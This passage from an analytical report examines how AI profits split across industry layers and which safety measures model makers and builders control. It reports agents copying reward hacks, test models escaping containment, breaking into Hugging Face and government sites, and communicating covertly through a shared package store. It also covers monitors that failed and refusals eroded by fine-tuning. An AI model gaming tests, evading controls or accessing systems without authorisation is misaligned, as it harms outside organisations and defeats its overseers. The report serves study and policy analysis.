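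Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital gave a more testable version in *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024). They wrote that the moves to cloud software and mobile phones had each produced around 20 application companies with over $1 billion in revenue, and they suspected that AI would do the same. Cursor passed $1 billion in revenue but now belongs to a model maker, and Harvey has passed $400 million. Sequoia has invested in Harvey, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it too could profit from more than one outcome.

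Even insiders with full access to the books have forecast badly. Galileo Research reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for $26 billion of revenue in 2026 and expected to become profitable in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic passed that revenue target by September and made an operating profit in the quarter in which the report appeared. Anthropic did better than it forecast, but projections that can be wrong by two years within two months deserve little weight when they extend to 2030, and OpenAI's leaked projections deserve the same caution.

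Share prices also reflect investors' forecasts. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion made sense if the company reached $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 with a gross margin of 40–50%. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50–60% a year from October's level to reach that range. The Associated Press reported that the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, so buyers expected even better results.

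However, investors haven't clearly favoured one layer. At that price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualised revenue. SpaceX paid about 15 times for Cursor, and investors valued Harvey at nearly 39 times. Harvey's high multiple may reflect faster expected growth from a small base, or a belief that it will keep more of each dollar of revenue, but we can't tell which from the multiple alone.

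### Four views of where profit goes next

Tunguz and the Sequoia investors, who make their living partly by investing in software companies, expect applications to do well. The best evidence for their view is that Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers, while many of its customers can leave almost at once. A builder that owns the customer relationship can use that freedom to bargain, as Spellbook did when it moved its spending, and can send routine work to an open-weight model. It also knows how a law firm or hospital works, and that knowledge takes longer to copy than a feature. The weakness in this view is that builders' customers can leave too, and many already have accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic.

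Anthropic makes the case for model makers in its prospectus, a document written to sell shares. Its customers spend more each year even though cheaper models exist, and it earns a high margin on every request. It also sells finished products such as Claude Code, so it can collect the application builder's share of a payment as well as the model maker's. Its largest hope is that AI will speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

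Anthropic warns in its amended filing, quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A single lab that pulled ahead this way could raise its prices, but if several labs accelerated together, they would still be in a price war, even with better models.

Chip makers and cloud providers have the simplest case for future profit, because they already earn it now. Every AI answer uses computing, whichever model or application wins, and Anthropic's commitments extend that income into the 2040s. The size of the profit could undo this position, because a chip maker that keeps more than half of its revenue gives every large customer a reason to design its own processors. Google already does, and Sacra mentions a 15-person team at Anthropic working on custom chips. Such efforts take years, so Nvidia's position looks safer in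 2028 than in 2035.

The remaining view is that the layers will merge. Since buying Cursor, SpaceX has owned a coding product, a model maker and data centres. It also rents computers to Anthropic. Anthropic is moving into infrastructure through Anthropic Direct, its programme for equipping dedicated data centres with chips, which it sometimes buys itself. Tully calls this totally new for the company, which spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half of the year.

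A company that operates in several layers can also move profit between them on paper. Google can set the internal prices it charges its Gemini app for using the model and its model business for using Google's chips, without customers noticing. If most AI companies were structured this way, the split of profit between models and applications would become an accounting choice, and companies could easily mislead a regulator that used it to decide whom to regulate.

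The author estimates about an 80% chance that chips and clouds together will still earn more gross profit from AI in 2028 than the other layers combined. The author also sees about a 70% chance that the leading model makers, counting their own products, will earn more gross profit than all independent application builders. The first estimate rests mainly on signed contracts. The second is less certain because a few large customers could change suppliers quickly.

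### What to watch by 2028

The thresholds below are also the author's judgement. Each is too far from the latest figure to be reached in an ordinary good or bad quarter, except where the current value already favours one view.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Value in 2028 and the view it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model makers' revenue per dollar of computing, over a full year | $1.72 at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 | Above $2.50: model makers. Below $1.25: chips and clouds |
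| Average gross margin of large independent builders, including free users | 25% and 60% in Bessemer's two groups, which may leave out free users | Above 70%: applications. Below 40%: the layers that supply them |
| Independent application companies with over $1 billion of revenue | No reliable count | 20 or more: applications. Five or fewer: model makers or merged companies |
| Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 14% in August 2026 | Above 40%: applications. Below 15%: makers of closed models |
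| Nvidia's net profit as a share of revenue | About 56% | Above 50%: chips. Below 35%: companies that design their own |
| Share of leading model makers' revenue from their own products | Not published | Above two thirds: merged companies |

The second and third indicators are weak evidence about applications unless they move together. Builders' average margin would rise if the weakest companies closed, and the number of billion-dollar builders could grow with investors' funding even if all of them were losing money. The last indicator would be the most useful to a regulator, because it would measure how much AI reaches users without going through an independent builder. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its shareholders may ask for the same figure.

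## Which risks can model makers reduce, and which can application builders reduce?

Chip makers have earned most of the profit from AI so far, but they have almost no influence over what a chatbot tells a teenager or which files an agent deletes. Model makers and application builders each have some of the access and information needed to prevent harm, and how much each has depends on the safety measure.

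### What each measure needs

| Measure | Who can take it | Information it needs | Who has that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Model maker | Which material teaches dangerous skills | Model maker, with specialists such as biologists |
| Training for behaviour | Model maker | How the model fails and what people will use it for | Model maker knows the failures, builders and deployers the uses |
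| Tests for dangerous abilities | Model maker | What the model can do with good tools and few restrictions | Model maker, before anyone else |
| Protecting the weights | Maker of a closed model | Who can reach the files | Model maker and its cloud |
| Monitoring API traffic | Model maker | Patterns across many requests from one person | Model maker sees the requests, the builder knows the people |
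| Instructions to the model | Builder | What the product is for | Builder |
| Tools and permissions | Builder and deployer | Which systems and files are sensitive | Deployer |
| Human approval of actions | Builder and deployer | Which actions are hard to undo | Deployer |
| Age checks | Builder | The user's age | The user, and sometimes an app store |
| Testing in the field of use | Builder and deployer | Real tasks, and what counts as a bad result | Deployer |
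| Logs | Builder | What the AI did, and for whom | Builder, with part of the record at the model maker |

A model maker's measures apply to every customer, so they have to be general. The maker might remove detailed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, for example, but the model would then be less useful to people developing vaccines. Using rewards to train the model to refuse some requests and answer others has the same difficulty, because the maker has to set this behaviour before it knows who will be asking.

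Model makers can test for dangerous abilities without knowing who their customers are. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such tests can themselves be dangerous, because a model maker has to loosen the safeguards to find out the worst a model can do.

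A builder's permissions are usually stronger than its instructions. Instructions are text that the model reads before the user's request, and the model can ignore them. Software outside the model enforces permissions, so an agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete a record, even if it misreads its task, unless it finds a flaw in that software. The strongest models can now sometimes find such flaws.

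Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard the more often a builder requires it. If a coding agent asks its user to approve 200 actions a day, most of them harmless, the user will probably start clicking yes without reading. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to make the final decision will rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. Approval works better if the builder reserves it for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, but only the deployer can say which actions those are in its business.

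A model maker's own tests can't fully replace testing where the model will be used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited number of its staff. Their everyday work exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. A hospital or bank will have its own kinds of failure, which no model maker's staff would run into.

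Information about risks also passes poorly between companies in the chain. Reed and colleagues explain that suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not have noticed a risk they created. A risk may also arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's, so examining either alone would not reveal it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how the model will be used. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project deadline is close, while the harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing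 email only if it refused to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary questions about bioengineering. A model that never produced a false sentence could still help a disinformation campaign, because true but misleading posts can do more damage than false ones. They cite research that found such posts on social media did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

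They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses. Application builders have a limited role in these defences, because a company that sells an email-writing tool can't see the page a phishing email links to any more than the model can, and an attacker can lie to both. Knowing the context helps builders much more in preventing accidents, where users have no reason to hide what they are doing.

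Narayanan and Kapoor do give the makers of closed models one important job, reviewing past traffic for signs of misuse. Judging an account after hundreds of requests is easier than judging a single request, and an attack that has already happened can reveal what the requests were for. But a builder's thousands of users may all reach the model maker through one account. The model maker can't follow any one of them unless the builder passes on information that tells them apart.

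In a direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe accepts that many measures belong at the level of the product or its use, but he objects to ruling out the model as a place to act. McDermid, Jia and Habli make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use "downstream safety" for the traditional engineering practice of judging a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Upstream safety covers what a model could do in any setting, such as explaining how to make a bomb or evading human control.

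Upstream dangers go with the model into every product built on it. Astra has the same ability to break into computers whether a builder puts it in a legal assistant or a game, although it needs tools before it can act. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to warn defenders early if AI became able to automate a complex cyberattack, so that they could prepare, and OpenAI's finding about Astra is that warning.

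The two sides disagree less once they consider how refusals affect legitimate users. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss sexual images made without the subject's consent. A model can't tell who has consented, so it can prevent such images only by refusing to make any nudes. They consider that restriction acceptable, but not a refusal to write any emails. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a marketing email comes from a phisher. Refusing them all would turn away 9,999 honest customers for each phisher. If one in ten requests for a working attack on a hospital's network comes from a criminal, refusing them all would turn away nine honest customers for each criminal. Those nine could apply for special access, as security teams did for Claude Mythos Preview.

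Help with weapons is harder to assign to either model makers or application builders. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that facts about pathogens are already on the internet and that the difficult parts are getting materials and doing the laboratory work. That is a good reason not to worry much about a model that repeats textbook facts, but a weaker one if the model can suggest why an experiment failed, because it is then helping with the laboratory work.

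Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating. Much of the evidence from 2026 is about reward hacking.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

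Most of the experiments used agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The team instructions also included an extra sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents with an empty record but without the sentence, 4 cheated. The sentence was true, and a builder could easily write it without meaning to invite cheating.

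Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped but did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated, since it still contained a method that worked.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When an agent posted a warning in the team chat before the system had marked the cheat as accepted or rejected, 20% of its teammates cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

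Vaid also tested whether agents kept cheating on a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. So a builder could probably limit this carryover by starting a new conversation for each task. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the same networks moved on to another problem.

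These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's position because the weights never changed. The wording of the instructions, the labels and the shared record are part of the harness, and the company that writes the harness can change them in an afternoon. A model maker that tested its agents one at a time would see Luna's 7% but miss the other results. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents raise an alarm before the code is accepted.

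But the model also mattered a great deal. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Builders can get that result by choosing Opus, but only Anthropic could have trained it. Vaid cites another team that found an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, and builders have to test each model in their own harness. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in real products.

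### Harm before there is a product

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. No customer was involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then searched other companies' computers for the test's answers.

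The problem had started in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Agents then used the store to swap discoveries and divide up work. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know its full extent. The alert that exposed the problem came on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note.

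OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

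Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model not intended for general release. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that it wasn't (Defense One, 2026), so they treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise.

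The two companies' incidents look similar but call for different remedies. Claude acted on false information, which Anthropic and Irregular could have corrected without changing the model. Some of OpenAI's agents had the information they needed. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Better instructions might not have been enough, so OpenAI also had to change how it trains and contains its models.

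The agents were pursuing a test score, not a secret plan. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own. The damage to Hugging Face was the same whatever the motive, but a model that cheats on hard tasks is a better-understood problem than one that hides lasting aims.

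OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company also extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

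The new monitoring only partly worked. On 20 September, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff took about two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand.

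OpenAI paused again, this time halting training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause just after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had used developer keys they found to reach government data, all of which turned out to be public. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for models still in research, which the company contains in isolated environments, and for models in internal use, which it monitors closely.

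None of the measures in the builder's half of the table could have prevented these incidents, because no builder was involved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses risks that arise without a builder by requiring safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. After the September escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring labs to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

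### Three cases

A companion chatbot acts as a friend or partner, and some users talk to it for hours a day. The main dangers are that it deepens a user's isolation or responds badly to someone who is thinking of suicide. The maker of a closed model can protect more users, because training the model to handle talk of suicide well helps every companion product that uses it. But the builder has most of the tools for reducing these risks. It writes the character's personality, stores its memories of the user, and can check the user's age and track how long they spend talking. This information can help the builder notice problems the model maker may miss, such as a fourteen-year-old sending 400 messages in a day that each look harmless.

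Age checks and limits on use have to come from the application builder, because nobody else has the information. However, a builder that earns more when people stay longer loses money by telling them to stop. A rule could correct this incentive but would be hard to enforce against many small companies, some of them abroad, which can switch to a downloaded model if their supplier becomes strict. A model maker that sells the chatbot itself has both sets of duties. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers from October 2026.

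Three companies can each reduce some of the risk from a coding agent with access to a bank's systems. The model maker shapes how readily the agent cheats or exceeds its task. The builder decides what the agent sees and which actions need approval. The bank grants the permissions, and only the bank knows which of two similar databases holds live accounts. In Vaid's experiments, a builder could have cut the share of Luna agents that cheated from nearly all to about a fifth by withholding the accepted label and allowing a warning. Switching the model to Opus 5.5 would have cut it to zero.

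The builder has a stronger incentive to prevent harm here than with the companion chatbot, because the bank suffers when the agent deletes something and can switch to another builder. The builder may still be tempted to have the agent ask for approval less often, since programmers dislike interruptions. Enforcement is also easier, because banks already have supervisors who can ask what the agent is allowed to do. The bank has the narrowest reach of the three companies, but restricting the agent's permissions is probably the cheapest precaution any of them can take.

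OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This rule suits the bank's permissions well. It is less clear who would be responsible for a team of agents that learned to cheat from a shared record, since that failure requires both a susceptible model and a badly designed record.

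The maker is the only company that can reduce the risks of an unreleased research model. The maker's reach is hard to measure by counting uses, because the model has no customers, but the people at risk include anyone whose computers the model can access. The maker's incentives are mixed. OpenAI twice stopped training without a legal order, at considerable cost, though both times after an incident. Each pause also gives competitors time to catch up.

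Regulators can't inspect failures they don't know about, so enforcement is harder than the small number of companies training such models would suggest. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics. TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached any patient's records, but the Australian government had to rely on the company for that finding.

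The research model earned nothing, yet it did more proven damage to outsiders than most products do. A regulator that looked for risk only where customers spent money would have missed it. Conversely, if the maker of the companion chatbot replaced its rented model with a free one, the model maker would lose all its income from the product, but the chatbot maker would still need to check the fourteen-year-old's age. A shift in revenue mainly changes how much each company gains or loses by taking precautions. The bank would still control the permissions, and OpenAI would still be the only company able to switch off its own training run.

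## Would lower profits weaken safety work at model makers?

Lower profits would probably force model makers to cut some safety work. OpenAI gave up weeks of training in 2026 to make its research models safer, and a poorer company might not have done the same. But the evidence so far suggests that close competition harms safety work more than thin margins do, and a company can have close competitors while earning a lot.

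### What caution costs

Part of the cost of safety work is computing. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If a model maker spends $25 of every $100 in revenue on computing for work that needs monitoring, a similar system would cost it another $5. A maker with an operating profit of $9 per $100 of revenue, roughly what Anthropic earned in the second quarter, would still keep $4, but one earning $3 would lose $2.

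Delay can cost far more. Models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of about six weeks. If rivals' releases made a new model outdated at that rate even before its launch, six extra weeks of testing would cost its maker half the model's lifetime sales. A maker that loses $100 of sales gives up $85 of gross profit at an 85% margin but only $20 at a 20% margin. A low-margin maker therefore has less to lose by waiting, though it also has less money to cover its expenses while it waits.

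High profits also pay for faster development. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If lower profits slowed capabilities and safety work equally, the gap between them might not widen.

Some customers will pay for safety, but they mainly pay for what protects them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. A bank gains from a coding agent that doesn't delete its records, but almost nothing extra from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Many businesses declined Claude Fable 5 over its data-retention rule. Competition for customers therefore supports reliability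 much better than protection for outsiders.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could lead AI developers to cut corners on safety. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of capability. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

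A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams then settle on a level of safety that none of them would gain by changing alone:

1. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ.
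2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team therefore loses ε/n.
3. Gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(e × n). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

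| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises it too, which surprised the researchers. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by the enmity, e, so a leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions.

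The model contains no prices or budgets, and falling profits could raise or lower the risk it predicts. If some model makers went out of business, the number of teams, n, would fall. If winning brought in less money, teams might mind losing less, which would lower e. But a company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has a strong reason to mind losing. The risk clearly rises when rivals have nearly equal capabilities, because a small cut in safety can then decide the race. Open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, and the leading closed models are even closer to each other.

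Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI companies. The first is that teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause. Others can bear much of the damage a real company causes, so the model may understate the temptation to cut corners. The second is that all safety work slows a team down. Training an agent not to cheat makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company has reason to do that work even in a race.

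### Anthropic's dropped promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 24 February, removed that promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

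The new policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could fit two years of past AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has already made that case, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it does.
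- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, a situation that several near-equal model makers could easily produce. The first commitment also resembles the leader's behaviour in the racing model, since Anthropic promises caution only while it leads. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may soon reach a similar threshold, so the wording could matter within months.

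In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its existing safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. It also blamed slow government action and inconclusive tests, but not a shortage of money. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

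Anthropic has become much richer since it dropped the promise, but so far it hasn't restored it. It made an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the quarter in which it dropped the promise, but by October it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. That is nearly twice what it had committed to pay suppliers over the following year. He reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic still won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

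The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine model makers, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI was spending far more cash than it received, while Google and Meta were earning enormous profits from advertising. Thin margins are therefore an unlikely explanation for the change. Competition is a better one, though all four companies also faced a US government that had become less interested in safety rules.

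Critics reject the argument that Anthropic had no choice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken and now expect only safety work that doesn't much interfere with business. The index's reviewers said the retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. In 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic's example and adopted similar policies within months. But a company can also do more than its written promises require. OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a risky model without comparable safeguards, yet it stopped training twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

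Public shareholders could add to the pressure on Anthropic, but they can't easily take control. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company run by the founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. These arrangements allow the founders to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but don't require them to.

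### Do makers of cheap models disclose less?

Outsiders can't compare safety budgets. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. Published work is easier to count. The papers in the table date from January 2023 to May 2026 and deal with extreme risks.

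| Company | Overall score out of 4.3 | Safety papers | Own published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 4 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | No |

The four companies without a framework of their own all release open-weight models, and several sell tokens very cheaply. So makers of cheap open models disclose less, but low margins may not be the cause, because these companies also differ from the top three in size, home country and the laws they face.

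Some comparisons suggest that money isn't the main explanation. Meta is far richer than Anthropic but published a fifth as many papers. Alibaba, a very large company, published four. xAI's owner, SpaceX, was wealthy, but the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Regulation doesn't fully explain the ranking either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the previous round of poor grades, according to Fortune (2025). But Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Some of the EU's deadlines had not yet arrived, however, when the institute collected its evidence. The reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, so those companies might have scored even lower without it.

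Disclosure is an imperfect measure of effort as well. Z.ai published no papers on the list but told the institute that it logs and analyses all internal use of its models. A company can also help other people's safety research while doing little of its own. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model more deeply than an API does, and DeepSeek releases some intermediate versions from training.

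Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic had no operating profit until the second quarter of 2026, but its safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. Investors covered the losses because they expected profits later. A bad year might therefore do little harm to safety research. A lasting belief among investors that application builders would keep the profit could do a lot of harm, because they would stop funding model makers, including their safety research.

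### Would application builders pay instead?

Builders have good reasons to pay for some safety work. Cursor had to find out why its model was making useless tool calls, because the problem affected its own customers. A builder that sells to banks will test its agent, and a large builder can ask its model supplier for test results or advance notice of model changes.

Research on how to keep any model honest, by contrast, is a public good. Once someone publishes a method, even companies that paid nothing can use it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save each of 1,000 equal-sized builders $100,000. The total benefit is $100 million, but no single builder would pay for the project. A builder with 15% of the market would save $15 million and could profitably fund the whole project. A shift of value to a few large builders would therefore damage this research much less than a shift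 to thousands of small ones.

Even a large builder would lack some things a model maker has, such as unreleased models to study. It might also keep useful discoveries secret. The index grades only model makers, so it can't show whether builders have begun to fund such research. In the clearest case so far of customers changing a model maker's safety practice, businesses opposed a safeguard, Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping, rather than asking for one.

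### Pooled and public money

A shared fund can support research that no single company would pay for. The UK government's AI Security Institute created one called the Alignment Project, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. The institute found no dedicated grants for outside safety research at Meta, xAI or the four companies without frameworks. Demand for such funding is high. When OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health, it received more than 1,000 applications.

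In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, made the largest private funding promise. It said it would spend at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI's risks as one of its main areas. But much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a lasting fall in model makers' profits would shrink this source of funding too. It would also shrink gifts from employees who own shares. If 5% of Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge for matching such gifts went to AI safety, that $100 million would be 13 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

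Governments could avoid this dependence by paying from general taxes or by charging a small levy on AI sales. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's annualised revenue in October would raise about $80 million a year, but it would raise less if model prices fell. A levy at the same rate on what the final customer pays would raise ten cents on a $100 purchase, however the builder and the model maker split the money. Companies that sell to the public would find it harder to free-ride, although a government would still have to decide which products count as AI.

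Outside money can't replace everything a model maker does. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI give their deepest model access only to a small number of testing partners, so a well-funded university may still have to work on older or weaker models. A public fund could pay for a better way to detect cheating, but it could hardly pay OpenAI to hold back a finished model for six weeks if that meant making up for the loss of half the model's sales.

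## What survives of safety training after others modify the model?

A company that fine-tunes another company's model can weaken the model's safety training, often without meaning to, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Application builders and hobbyists have published thousands of modified models, so the safety of an AI product depends partly on how much of the original safety training remains.

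### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make its answers more like the examples a builder provides. If every example is a medical consultation, none of them reinforces the model's refusal to help make an illegal drug. A change that improves the medical answers can also make the model less likely to refuse, and nothing in the training corrects this.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary public collections of instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests of kinds that the makers' policies prohibit. Both models became less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. The researchers suggested that a model may forget its earlier safety training, or that learning to be as helpful as possible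 may conflict with refusing.

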